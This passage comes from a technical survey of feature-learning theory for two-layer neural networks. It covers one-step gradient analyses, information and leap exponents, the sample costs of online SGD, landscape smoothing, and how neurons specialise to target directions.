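with half of its variance at degree 2 and half at degree 4. The inputs had 10 coordinates, and the label noise had variance 1. They compared their algorithm with random features and with the neural tangent kernel at widths 100 and 1,000, tuned the weight decay of each method on held-out data, and repeated each run with 10 random seeds.

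Both kernel models learned the quadratic part and stopped at an excess error of 1/2. Even with 100 neurons, the one-step algorithm's error fell from near 1 to almost zero without leveling off at 1/2. The degree-2 part reveals the direction, and once that is known, fitting the quartic is a one-dimensional problem.

The experiment is small, however. In 10 dimensions there are 715 independent degree-4 Hermite polynomials, so a random-features model with 100 neurons is too narrow to represent a general quartic, whatever the sample size. Its failure at that width is weaker evidence about how much data it needs than its failure at width 1,000. The target also suits the algorithm, because its degree-2 part is large.

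The learned weights can also be reused for a second task whose target is a different polynomial of degree p with the same relevant subspace. Damian and colleagues prove that after training on about d²r examples of the first task, retraining the second layer on about $r^p$ examples of the new task is enough, regardless of d.

In the experiment, the new target was $He_3$ of the hidden coordinate, up to scale. With d or fewer examples of the first task, the network made no progress on the new task until it had about d³ examples of it. With at least d² examples of the first task, a handful of new examples reduced the error. Because the weight decay has erased the initial weights, the features carry almost no information about directions outside the old subspace, so training on the first task does not help the network learn a new task that depends on one of those directions.

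### The size of the step

The large step is essential. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) compares two step sizes in a setting that keeps the linear part of the labels, with the numbers of examples, input coordinates and neurons all growing in proportion. In this setting, the order-1 term dominates, and the gradient of the first-layer weight matrix is close to a rank-one matrix. All the neurons move along the same vector, the average of $y_ix_i$, by amounts proportional to their second-layer weights.

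*A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (Moniri, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for this vector's overlap with the true direction. For noiseless labels from the neuron σ(t) = 2Φ(t) − 1, the formula gives 0.70 at n = d and 0.95 at n = 10d.

Whether the network can use this direction depends on how far the neurons move. If the step size stays constant as the width $m$ grows, each neuron moves by only about $1/\sqrt m$. Ba and colleagues prove that, in this case, ridge regression on the updated features beats ridge regression on the initial features at any fixed ratio of examples to dimensions. They also prove that it cannot beat the best linear predictor. The gain over the initial features disappears as $m/d$ goes to infinity.

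With a step size of order $\sqrt m$, each neuron moves by an amount of order 1, and the network can learn nonlinear functions of the hidden coordinate z. Ba and colleagues keep the initial weights, so an updated neuron computes σ(κz + ξ), where κ depends on how far the neuron moved and ξ is roughly Gaussian noise from its initial weights. Averaging over many neurons with similar κ smooths out the noise. If σ = erf, the average is $\mathrm{erf}(\kappa z/\sqrt3)$, which equals the target erf(z) when $\kappa = \sqrt3$. The prediction error is then of order d/n, whereas a kernel's error stays above a constant at this sample size. For other pairs of activation and link function, the smoothed neuron may fit the link badly, and Ba and colleagues expect that learning even a single-index target will usually take more than one step.

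Between these two step sizes, the network gains one polynomial degree at a time. Moniri and colleagues let the step size grow as $n^\alpha$. For α below 1/4, the updated features contain one new component, which is linear in the estimated direction. They also contain a quadratic component for α between 1/4 and 1/3, and a cubic one as well between 1/3 and 3/8. With the largest steps, according to *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024), the network can approximate non-polynomial functions of the estimated direction.

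The updated network is still a kernel method once its first layer stops moving, but its kernel now depends on the labels. Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, show that for large steps the new kernel is close to

$$K_1(x,x') = K_0(\Gamma^{1/2}x,\,\Gamma^{1/2}x'), \qquad \Gamma = A\,I + B\,uu^T,$$

where $K_0$ is the initial kernel, A and B are numbers, and B grows with the square of the step size. The step thus has the same effect as stretching the inputs along u and then applying the old kernel. Recursive feature machines do this deliberately.

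### The size of the batch, and a few more steps

Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*, determined which directions one gradient step can find for a given batch size (the number of examples the step averages over). Let ℓ be the target's information exponent. If the batch is smaller than $d^\ell$ by any fixed power of d, the fraction of each neuron's weight inside the relevant subspace goes to zero. With a batch of order $d^\ell$ and a suitably large step, the neurons reach a constant overlap with the directions in the target's degree-ℓ part and together span them.

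If the target has a linear part, then ℓ = 1 and the degree-1 part has only one direction. A single step then finds only that direction, however large the batch, unless the linear part is removed first. The d² examples in Damian and colleagues' result correspond to ℓ = 2, and Dandi and colleagues prove that one step needs at least that many.

More steps can find more directions without larger batches. Take the target

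$$z_1 + z_2 + z_1^2 - z_2^2 = (z_1+z_2) + (z_1+z_2)(z_1-z_2).$$

The first step, with a batch size of order d, finds the direction of $z_1+z_2$. A linear method cannot detect $z_1-z_2$, because the label rises with it when $z_1+z_2$ is positive and falls with it when $z_1+z_2$ is negative, and the two effects cancel on average. After the first step, the neurons respond to $z_1+z_2$, so the factor σ′(w · x) in the next gradient weights the two groups of examples differently. The effects no longer cancel, so the second step finds $z_1-z_2$.

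Changing one sign to get $z_1+z_2+z_1^2+z_2^2$ prevents this, because the part that depends on $z_1-z_2$ is then proportional to its square, whatever the value of $z_1+z_2$. The label is equally likely to be high for positive and negative values of $z_1-z_2$, so the weighted average still cancels. Dandi and colleagues prove that with fresh batches of order d, no fixed number of steps finds this direction. In their general rule, each step adds the directions on which the label depends linearly, on average, when the coordinates found so far are held fixed. Targets whose directions can all be found this way have a *staircase* structure. The table below applies the rule to several targets.

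| Target | One step, batch of order d | One step, batch of order d², linear part removed | Several steps, fresh batches of order d |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1 + z_1z_2$ | $z_1$ | $z_1$ and $z_2$ | $z_1$, then $z_2$ |
| $z_1 + z_2z_3$ | $z_1$ | $z_2$ and $z_3$ | $z_1$ only |
| $z_1+z_2+z_1^2-z_2^2$ | $z_1+z_2$ | both directions | $z_1+z_2$, then $z_1-z_2$ |
| $z_1+z_2+z_1^2+z_2^2$ | $z_1+z_2$ | both directions | $z_1+z_2$ only |
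| $z_1^3-3z_1$ | none | none | none |

In the second row, the separate linear fit supplies the $z_1$ term that the neurons miss after the larger step.

A network with a number of neurons proportional to d can sometimes predict well without finding every direction, because its second layer can fit any function of the directions found, as well as terms that are linear in the others. After one step on $z_1 + z_1z_2$, the neurons have found only $z_1$, but the second layer can still learn the product because it is linear in $z_2$ once $z_1$ is fixed. In simulations with d = 256, Dandi and colleagues found that one step greatly reduced the error on this target compared with random features, but gave no such gain on $z_1 + z_2z_3$. They prove this behavior when the numbers of neurons and examples are both proportional to d, and conjecture a version for higher powers of d.

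### Whether this says anything about ordinary training

Training in practice differs from the procedure in these proofs, which freezes the second layer while the first one trains, stops training the first layer after one step or a few, and often uses separate examples for the two layers. Damian and colleagues list joint training of both layers as an open problem. The result about the direction of the first gradient holds for any network that starts near zero output, but the need for d² examples and the quality of the final fit could result from stopping early.

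The d² requirement comes from stopping early. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, 2025) keep the second layer frozen and train the first for T steps, reusing the same examples. They start from very small weights, so the network's output stays near zero and the neurons barely affect one another. With the square loss, each step then multiplies every weight vector by the same matrix, which is the sample version of H up to scale. Repeating this multiplication is *power iteration*, a standard way to find leading eigenvectors.

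The multiplication shrinks the noise at every step. Scale H so that its largest eigenvalue is 1, and let κ now stand for the ratio of its largest to its smallest nonzero eigenvalue. After T steps, the weakest relevant direction has a relative size of about $\kappa^{-T}/\sqrt d$, while the noise has shrunk to about $(d/n)^{T/2}$. The signal wins when

$$n \gtrsim \kappa^2\,d^{\,1+1/T}.$$

One step again requires d² examples. For d = 1,000, and leaving out κ, that is a million examples, compared with about 32,000 for two steps and 10,000 for three.

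Too many steps also cause failure, because all the neurons turn towards the strongest eigenvector and the weaker directions fade. Zhang and colleagues therefore stop after about $\sqrt{\log d/\log\kappa}$ steps, or four steps for d = 1,000 and κ = 2. The number of examples is then close to proportional to d. This is consistent with the negative result of Dandi and colleagues, because they hold the number of steps fixed as d grows and draw a new batch of order d at each step.

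Zhang and colleagues also trained a network of four quadratic neurons with Adam, a standard optimiser, on the target $x_1^2 + \tfrac12x_2^2$, scaled to a fixed size. They measured the smallest exponent $a$ for which $d^a$ examples were enough. As $d$ grew, $a$ fell towards 1, so at least on this easy target, the advantage over $d^2$ does not depend on their artificial schedule.

Stopping early also means that high accuracy requires many neurons, however much data is available. After one step, the neurons point in random directions inside the relevant subspace, and the second layer must combine them to fit the target. Zhou and Ge (2024), in *How does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, point out that reaching an error ε this way takes a number of neurons that grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(r)}$. They study labels generated by a small ReLU network, with a full-rank matrix H as before, and continue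 to train both layers with weight decay that halves each epoch. They prove that once the loss is below a threshold, gradient descent recovers the labelling network to any accuracy, with a width that does not depend on ε. In the limit, every neuron either lines up exactly with a neuron of the labelling network or shrinks to zero.

In this proof, Zhou and Ge get from the first step to the low-loss region by freezing the directions of the neurons and solving a convex problem for their sizes. They describe the convergence of joint training between the early and final stages as an open problem. Their main theorem also uses the exact population loss, although they say standard arguments extend it to a polynomial number of examples.

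Training both layers jointly from the start can also do harm that the one-step analyses do not show. Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, trained a network this way, using each example once, and tracked the part of the first-layer weights outside the relevant subspace. This part developed a few strong patterns shared across neurons, rather than remaining random noise, and these patterns add variance to the predictions.

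In one simulation with 1,000 input coordinates, 1,000 neurons and 2,000 examples, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between these outside parts rose from at most about 4 at the start to 63. Letting the neurons move inside the relevant subspace while freezing the directions of their outside parts gave a lower test error than ordinary training. This requires knowing the relevant subspace in advance, so it is useful for diagnosing the problem but not as a training method.

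## Proofs about stochastic gradient descent from a random start

The one-step proofs describe a neuron's first gradient step. *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent on Non-Convex Losses from High-Dimensional Inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) follows a neuron from a random start until it points along the hidden direction. Except for the easiest link functions, stochastic gradient descent uses nearly all the data to get away from the random start.

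### One neuron and its overlap

In the simplest case, the label is $y = g(u \cdot x)$ plus noise, the inputs are standard Gaussian, and the neuron $g(w \cdot x)$ has the same link function as the label. *Online SGD* draws one new example at each step, moves $w$ a small distance down the gradient of the squared error on that example, and rescales $w$ to length 1. The number of steps therefore equals the number of examples.

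Averaged over the inputs, the loss depends on w only through the overlap ρ. If $g = \sum_j c_j h_j$ is the Hermite expansion of the link function, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - g(w\cdot x))^2\big] = 2\sum_{j \ge 1} c_j^2\,(1 - \rho^j) + \text{noise variance}.$$

At a random start, ρ is close to 0, so the lowest power of ρ outweighs the others. The exponent of that power is the information exponent k, the smallest j ≥ 1 with $c_j \neq 0$.

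- **k = 1:** the functions z and z³, the ReLU and the sigmoid.
- **k = 2:** z² and |z|, the two standard versions of phase retrieval.
- **k = 3:** z³ − 3z.

A small change to a link function can thus change its exponent, as z³ and z³ − 3z show.

Gradient descent on the average loss moves w along the unit sphere towards u. The part of u that is tangent to the sphere at w is u − ρw, with squared length 1 − ρ². The overlap therefore changes at the rate

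$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = 2(1-\rho^2)\sum_{j \ge 1} j\,c_j^2\,\rho^{\,j-1} \;\approx\; C\,\rho^{\,k-1}(1-\rho^2),$$

where t is the number of steps times the step size and $C = 2k\,c_k^2$. The approximation holds near ρ = 0, and it is exact if the link function has only one degree.

The right-hand side is positive for every ρ between 0 and 1, so a positive overlap keeps growing toward 1. But if k is at least 2, the rate is zero at ρ = 0 and tiny nearby. When k is odd and at least 3, a neuron with a negative overlap drifts up to ρ = 0 and gets stuck there. The theorems therefore assume a positive initial overlap, which half of all random neurons have. For an even link function, such as z², the sign does not matter.

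### What the escape costs

Leave out the constant C and the factor 1 − ρ², and start from $\rho_0 = 1/\sqrt d$. For k = 1 the overlap grows at a constant rate and reaches a constant size in time of order 1. For k = 2 it grows exponentially and needs time of about ½ log d. For larger k, integrating the equation gives

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,k-2}} = \frac{1}{\rho_0^{\,k-2}} - (k-2)\,t,$$

so the escape takes a time τ of order $d^{(k-2)/2}$. With d = 1,000 and k = 3, τ is about 32.

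This would be enough if each step followed the average gradient. But the gradient from one example has a random component of order 1 along u, while its average along u is about $\rho^{k-1}$. For k = 3 in 1,000 dimensions, that average starts at 0.001. The random components of different examples are independent, so after T steps of size η they add up to about $\eta\sqrt T$.

$$\eta\,T \gtrsim \tau \quad\text{(enough time to escape)}, \qquad \eta\sqrt T \lesssim \frac{1}{\sqrt d} \quad\text{(noise below the starting overlap)}.$$

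Together they give $T \approx d\,\tau^2$ and $\eta \approx 1/(d\,\tau)$. For k ≥ 3, the step size is about $d^{-k/2}$ and the number of examples is about $d^{k-1}$. In 1,000 dimensions with k = 3, that means a step size of about 0.00003 and about a million examples.

A larger step size would not speed up learning, because each step also adds noise of length $\eta\sqrt d$ in directions unrelated to u. At the step size above, this noise accumulates over the run to a length of order 1, comparable to the neuron's own length. With larger steps, it would overwhelm the drift towards u.

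For k = 2, the two conditions give d log² d examples. The overlap grows exponentially, so later noise matters less, and a more careful count gives about d log d.

| k | Example | Escape time τ | Examples | With d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU | 1 | d | 1,000 |
| 2 | z² | log d | d log d | 7,000 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | √d | d² | 1 million |
| 4 | z² exp(−z²) | d | d³ | 1 billion |

Ben Arous and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match these rates up to logarithmic factors. The overlap tends to 1 with more examples than this, but it stays close to 0 for the whole run with fewer examples and step sizes up to the order used above.

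One giant step needs a batch of order $d^k$, while many small steps need fewer samples in total by a factor of $d$. The giant step has to raise the overlap from $1/\sqrt d$ to a constant all at once. The small steps only have to double it at first, and the larger overlap then gives later steps a stronger signal.

### Why the loss looks flat and then drops

For the link function z³ − 3z, the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to 1 − ρ³. Solving the noise-free overlap equation with d = 1,000 gives the following progress towards an overlap of 0.9.

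| Overlap | Share of the time used | Share of the removable loss gone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.06 | 50% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 73% |

Doubling the overlap from 0.03 to 0.06 takes half of the time and changes the loss by a few hundredths of a percent. The loss curve shows a long plateau followed by a sudden drop, although the neuron turns towards u throughout.

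Ben Arous and colleagues call these two stages the *search phase* and the *descent phase*. They prove that once the overlap passes any fixed constant, a number of examples proportional to d is enough to bring it close to 1, whatever the information exponent. For k = 3 and d = 1,000, the descent phase uses on the order of a thousand examples out of a million.

In their simulations in 3,000 dimensions, SGD from random starts received 300,000 examples for z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z. The overlap stayed near zero for most of each run, and runs on the same problem left this region at different times. When the neuron started at an overlap of 0.5, SGD converged quickly for both link functions, and the runs closely followed the noise-free curve.

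### Smoothing the landscape

The $d^{k-1}$ cost is specific to plain online SGD. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, reduce it to about $d^{k/2}$ by changing the loss function. They replace the loss at w by its average over random points around w:

$$L_\lambda(w) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[L\left(\frac{w + \lambda z}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}}\right)\right],$$

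where z is a random unit vector at right angles to w and λ sets how far away the points are. For L they use the *correlation loss*, $1 - y\,g(w \cdot x)$, which leaves out the square of the neuron's own output.

Take k = 3, where the useful part of the loss is ρ³. At a nearby point, the overlap is $(\rho + \lambda s)/\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$, where s = z · u is as often positive as negative and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$. Averaging the cube over z gives

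$$\frac{\rho^3 + 3\rho\,\lambda^2/d}{(1+\lambda^2)^{3/2}}.$$

The new term is linear in ρ, so its slope does not vanish at ρ = 0. The theorem allows λ up to $d^{1/4}$, which is 5.6 for d = 1,000. At λ = 5.6, smoothing shrinks the slope at a random start by a factor of about 6. It shrinks the noise by a factor of nearly 200, because the random parts of the gradient at different points mostly cancel. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore improves about thirtyfold.

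For d = 1,000, the number of examples needed falls from a million to about 32,000 for k = 3, and from a billion to a million for k = 4. Once the overlap is close to 1, the algorithm switches smoothing off and needs another d/ε examples to reach error ε. Damian and colleagues tested this for k = 3, 4 and 5 in 256 to 8,192 dimensions, and the number of examples needed grew as d to a power close to k/2. They also show that k/2 is the best possible exponent for a class of methods that average the label times a function of the input, which a later section covers.

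As λ grows without bound, smoothing turns into a classical calculation called the *partial trace*. For z³ − 3z, this is the average of

$$y_i\,\big(\|x_i\|^2 - d - 2\big)\,x_i,$$

which is Brillinger's estimator with each example weighted by the length of its input. Brillinger's unweighted average is zero for this link function, because examples with a small |u · x| push it one way and examples with a large |u · x| push it equally far the other way. Long inputs have a large |u · x| slightly more often, so weighting by length upsets the balance.

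*Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* attributes the inefficiency of plain SGD to its failure to use the lengths of the inputs. Rescaling all the inputs to the same length hardly changes SGD's path. Although the length alone gives no information about u, any method that ignores it needs a running time of at least order $d^k$ for Gaussian inputs, compared with about $d^{k/2+1}$ for the best methods.

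Explicit smoothing may not be necessary. In *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging*, Wei, Damian and Lee (2026) add so much random noise to gradient descent that the neuron's weight vector $w$ moves almost uniformly over the sphere. Its overlap with $u$ stays near $1/\sqrt d$, but for odd $k$ the average of all its positions points along $u$. For even $k$, opposite positions cancel, so the direction comes from the top eigenvector of the average of $ww^T$ instead. On the order of $d^{\lceil k/2 \rceil}$ examples is enough, and a final run of online SGD reduces this to order $d^{k/2}$.

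This method reuses a fixed set of examples over many steps, so it needs less data but more computation. Wei and colleagues conjecture that the noise in ordinary minibatch SGD has the same effect, but nobody has proved it.

### Staircases and leaps

As in the proofs about a few large steps, finding one direction can make the next one easier to find, and this also determines the cost of online SGD. Take inputs with coordinates ±1 and compare two targets in 1,000 dimensions:

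$$z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_1z_2z_3.$$

A neuron's weights on the three relevant coordinates, $w_1, w_2, w_3$, each start at about 0.03 in size. For the single product, the average gradient for $w_1$ is proportional to $w_2w_3$, which is about 0.001 at the start. The same holds for the other two weights, so all three have to grow together from very small values. This is the k = 3 problem again, and it takes about d² examples.

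In the longer target, the term $z_1$ gives $w_1$ a gradient of order 1 from the start. As $w_1$ grows, the term $z_1z_2$ gives $w_2$ a gradient proportional to $w_1$, and later $z_1z_2z_3$ gives $w_3$ a gradient proportional to $w_1w_2$. The neuron learns one coordinate at a time, and on the order of d examples are enough for all three, a thousand times fewer than without the added terms.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turn this into a general measure, the *leap exponent*. They expand the target as a sum of products of coordinates, or of products of Hermite polynomials if the inputs are Gaussian. For any order of the terms, each term has a total degree in the coordinates that no earlier term contains. The leap exponent is the largest of these degrees, under the order that makes this maximum smallest. Targets with a leap exponent of 1 have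 the *staircase property*.

For example, $z_1 + z_1z_2z_3$ has a leap exponent of 2, because the second term brings in two new coordinates at once. High degree alone costs nothing. With Gaussian inputs, the target

$$He_2(z_1) + He_2(z_2) + He_2(z_3) + He_3(z_1)He_8(z_3)$$

also has a leap exponent of 2, because the first three terms already contain every coordinate in the last one. For a target with a single direction, the leap exponent is the information exponent.

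Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a fully connected network with a rotationally symmetric initialization needs about d online SGD steps to learn a target with leap exponent L = 1 or 2, and about $d^{L-1}$ steps for larger L. The table compares this scaling with that of kernels for ±1 inputs, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Target | Leap exponent | Online SGD | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3$ | 1 | d | d³ |
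| $z_1 + z_1z_2z_3$ | 2 | d | d³ |
| $z_1z_2z_3$ | 3 | d² | d³ |
| $z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4z_5z_6$ | 3 | d² | d⁶ |
| $z_1z_2z_3z_4z_5z_6$ | 6 | d⁵ | d⁶ |

The conjecture excludes some exceptional targets, such as $z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_1z_2z_3$. The three coordinates play identical roles in this target, so every neuron first aligns with their sum and then needs many more steps to weight them differently. Almost any change to the four coefficients removes the problem.

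With Gaussian inputs, the leap exponent also depends on the choice of axes. The target $z_1 + z_2 + z_1z_2$ looks like a staircase with leap exponent 1. In the rotated coordinates $v_1 = (z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $v_2 = (z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$, it becomes $\sqrt2\,v_1 + \tfrac12(v_1^2 - v_2^2)$, where $v_2$ appears only as a square, so the exponent is 2. SGD has no preferred axes here, so the largest leap exponent over all rotations, which is 2, determines how many steps it needs. Exponents 1 and 2 both require about $d$ steps, so the increase here is only logarithmic.

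### From saddle to saddle

A *saddle point* is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. For a single neuron with k ≥ 2, every point with ρ = 0 is a saddle, and a random start is close to this set. With several directions, according to Bruna and Hsu, gradient descent goes through a sequence of saddles. The loss drops each time gradient descent finds new directions and fits the terms that depend on them. The loss then stays flat until the next directions emerge, because the remaining terms give almost no gradient.

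Abbe and colleagues show this in a simulation with 100 coordinates of ±1. They trained both layers of a 300-neuron network on

$$z_1 + z_1z_2\cdots z_5 + z_1z_2\cdots z_9 + z_1z_2\cdots z_{14}.$$

The terms bring in 1, 4, 4 and 5 new coordinates. The network learned the terms in that order, in roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps. Five-layer networks trained on a similar target had the same plateaus, which became more pronounced as the number of coordinates increased from 50 to 400.

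When the information exponent is 2, the length of each plateau depends on an eigenvalue of the average Hessian H from the one-step analysis. H has one eigenvector for each relevant direction, and the eigenvalue λ measures how strongly the label depends on that direction at degree 2. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) describes a cascade in which gradient descent passes these eigenvectors in order of decreasing λ and spends about log(d)/λ time near each one. Networks with small starting weights also show plateaus and drops in other settings, including deep linear networks, according to the literature review in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs* (2026).

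The theorem of Abbe and colleagues covers less than their simulations do. It requires targets whose terms are nested, so that each term contains all the coordinates of the one before, and the new coordinates in each term must contribute at least two degrees. It also uses one fixed step size, small enough for the largest leap D, so a smaller leap D′ takes about $d^{(D+D')/2-1}$ steps instead of $d^{D'-1}$. For example, if the leaps are 2 and 4, the first plateau lasts d² steps rather than d. Changing the step size during training recovers the faster rate when the leaps increase. In the simulations, a fixed step size seemed to achieve the faster rate anyway, and Abbe and colleagues do not have an explanation for this.

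A network that has found the relevant directions may still fit the labels slowly. On $z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3$ with 50 Gaussian coordinates, the first layer of a two-layer network soon aligned with the three relevant coordinates, but the network was then slow to fit the terms. A five-layer network fitted them faster.

### What the proofs assume

**The link function.** In the single-neuron theorems, the neuron has the correct link function. With a different link function, the loss contains products of the two functions' Hermite coefficients instead of the squares $c_j^2$, and some of these products can be negative. Ben Arous and colleagues give an example in which the degree-2 product is positive and the degree-4 product is negative. The neuron escapes from the start as usual, but stops at an overlap of about 0.71. If the degree-2 product is negative, the neuron never escapes in polynomial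 time. If a linear neuron tries to fit z² − 1, the average loss is the same everywhere on the sphere, so the neuron moves only at random.

**The algorithm.** Rescaling w after every step and using tiny steps make the analysis tractable, but ordinary training does neither. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, prove that dropping both does not avoid the cost. With one example per step, each update to a neuron's weights is a multiple of the input, so after T steps

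$$w_T = w_0 - \eta\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\,x_t$$

for some numbers $a_t$. If the $a_t$ were constants, this would be a random walk with no preferred direction, and its overlap with u would stay near $1/\sqrt d$. The real $a_t$ depend on the data. Barzilai and Shamir show that the overlap still stays small for about $d^{k-1}$ steps, as long as the average gradient is weak and rare, very large values of $a_t$ do not dominate.

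This result holds for two-layer networks with common activation functions and step sizes up to about $1/\sqrt d$. For deeper networks, the proof assumes that the input dimension is much larger than the square of the first layer's width, and that the largest gradients stay within a constant factor of typical ones. It also uses the correlation loss and a bounded target, which rules out z³ − 3z but allows z² exp(−z²).

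**The inputs.** Most of these theorems assume Gaussian or ±1 inputs. *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* extends the single-direction theory to any distribution that looks the same from every direction, and finds that for these distributions the method needing the fewest examples may no longer be the fastest. When the learner picks its own inputs, the exponent is no longer a useful guide to how well SGD does, according to *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026).

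Reusing examples can reduce the number needed, because taking two steps on the same example has an effect similar to transforming its label before training on it. The *generative exponent* is the smallest information exponent that such a transformation can produce. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) argues that the learning rate helps determine whether the original information exponent or the generative exponent applies. A later section covers this.

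Abbe and colleagues train the first layer before the second and start with second-layer weights so small that the network's output stays near zero, so each neuron moves independently of the others. The prediction error doesn't shrink during this stage, and the weights would keep growing after finding the relevant coordinates if the algorithm didn't cap them. It caps each coordinate separately, which is why the theorem requires the relevant directions to be coordinate axes. In ordinary training, the first neurons to learn a direction reduce the prediction error, which changes how the other neurons move.

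## Proofs about how neurons divide the directions among themselves

A network that has found the relevant subspace may still have every neuron pointing at a mixture of the relevant directions. *Specialisation* is the stage of training at which single neurons align with single directions. In the 1990s, the physicists David Saad and Sara Solla studied it in networks with a handful of neurons and found that the error stayed on a long plateau, where every neuron overlapped equally with every target direction. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) recount in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* that the plateau ends because small initial differences between neurons grow exponentially until the overlaps are no longer equal.

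Most recent proofs use the *orthogonal multi-index* target

$$f_\star(x) = \sum_{p=1}^{P} a_p\,\varphi(v_p \cdot x),$$

where $v_1,\dots,v_P$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another and $a_p$ is the strength of direction p. The neurons in the trained network use the same function φ, so a perfect fit puts at least one neuron on each $v_p$.

### Why a quadratic signal reveals only the subspace

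Let all the strengths be 1 and let $\varphi = h_2$, the normalised degree-2 Hermite polynomial. Up to a constant and a scale, the target is then $z_1^2 + \dots + z_P^2$, the squared length of the input's projection onto the relevant subspace. Rotating the directions inside the subspace does not change this length. With two directions,

$$z_1^2 + z_2^2 = \Big(\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2,$$

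so no method can tell $z_1$ and $z_2$ from their rotated versions, however many examples it has. The same rotation turns $z_1^4 + z_2^4$ into a different function, which contains the product $z_1^2z_2^2$. A degree-4 part therefore identifies the individual directions.

Ren and Lee (2024), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models*, study targets that contain both kinds of signal, with $\varphi = h_2 + h_L$ as the simplest case and L at least 3. Let $\rho_p$ be a neuron's overlap with $v_p$. Before rescaling to length 1, the average gradient changes this overlap at the rate

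$$2\rho_p + L\,\rho_p^{\,L-1}.$$

The degree-2 term multiplies all P relevant overlaps by the same factor. They grow relative to the irrelevant coordinates, but their ratios stay the same. For two directions p and q, the exact statement is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\rho_p^2}{\rho_q^2} = 2L\,\big(\rho_p^{\,L-2} - \rho_q^{\,L-2}\big),$$

in which the degree-2 terms have cancelled. At a random start the right-hand side is tiny, so training goes through two stages. In a time of about ¼ log(d/P), the neuron turns into the relevant subspace and keeps nearly the same mixture of directions that it started with. Then the degree-L term amplifies the largest overlap until the neuron points along that one direction. Which direction it ends up on depends on which of its P overlaps happened to be largest at the start.

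The quadratic part saves a great deal of data even though it cannot pick a direction. The previous section's estimate for online SGD was $d\tau^2$ examples, where τ is the escape time. Here the label is a sum of P terms, so each gradient has about P times the variance, and the estimate becomes $P\,d\,\tau^2$. Without a quadratic part, the largest squared overlap has to grow from about 1/d, which takes $\tau \approx d^{L/2-1}$. With one, it starts the second stage at about 1/P, which takes only $\tau \approx P^{L/2-1}$. The number of examples falls from about $P\,d^{L-1}$ to about

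$$d\,P^{L-1}.$$

For d = 1,000, P = 10 and L = 4, that is a million examples instead of 10 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. The information exponent of $h_2 + h_4$ is 2, which implies only that the subspace is easy to find. Ren and Lee point out that the number of examples needed to find the individual directions also depends on the higher-degree terms.

In their theorem, the first layer trains on the correlation loss, so neurons do not affect one another, and ridge regression then fits the second layer. The theorem also requires the directions to have equal strengths. Otherwise, the degree-2 part would turn every neuron towards the strongest direction, as happens when power iteration runs for too long.

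### Who gets which direction

The correlation loss does nothing to prevent several neurons from settling on the same direction. Ordinary training minimises the squared error, which makes neurons compete. In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) prove results for training both layers together on the squared error, using each example once and starting from very small weights. They assume that φ is even with an information exponent k above 2, and they allow the strengths $a_p$ to differ widely.

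In the network Ren and colleagues study, neuron j contributes $\|w_j\|^2\,\varphi(\bar w_j \cdot x)$, where $\bar w_j$ is its weight vector scaled to length 1. A neuron's size hardly changes until its direction nearly matches a target direction, and then grows quickly to match that direction's strength. Once it does, the target direction no longer contributes to the error, so it stops attracting the other neurons. Ren and colleagues call this *automatic deflation*.

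A greedy rule matches neurons to directions. For $\varphi = h_4$, it pairs the neuron and direction with the largest $a_p\rho^2$ at the start of training, removes both, and repeats with the rest. For example, three neurons and two directions in 1,000 dimensions might have the following initial values of $1000\,a_p\rho^2$.

| Neuron | Direction 1 | Direction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.2 |
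| C | 0.5 | 1.2 |

An isolated neuron reaches a direction at time $1/(8a_p\rho^2)$, so neuron A reaches direction 1 at time 31. Neuron B is pulled more strongly towards direction 1 than towards direction 2 and would have reached direction 1 at time 42, but by then A has fitted that term and the pull is gone. Neuron B instead reaches direction 2 at time 57. Neuron C would have taken until time 104, when nothing is left to fit, so it stays close to zero in size.

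The proof has to show that noise does not change the winners of these races. The gap between the winner and the runner-up can be much smaller than the values themselves, and the step size must be small enough to keep the accumulated noise below this gap. The number of examples needed for all P directions is about $d^{k-1}$ times a power of P, divided by the square of the weakest strength. An earlier analysis of training the layers one at a time on the correlation loss needed a number of neurons that grew exponentially with the inverse of the weakest strength.

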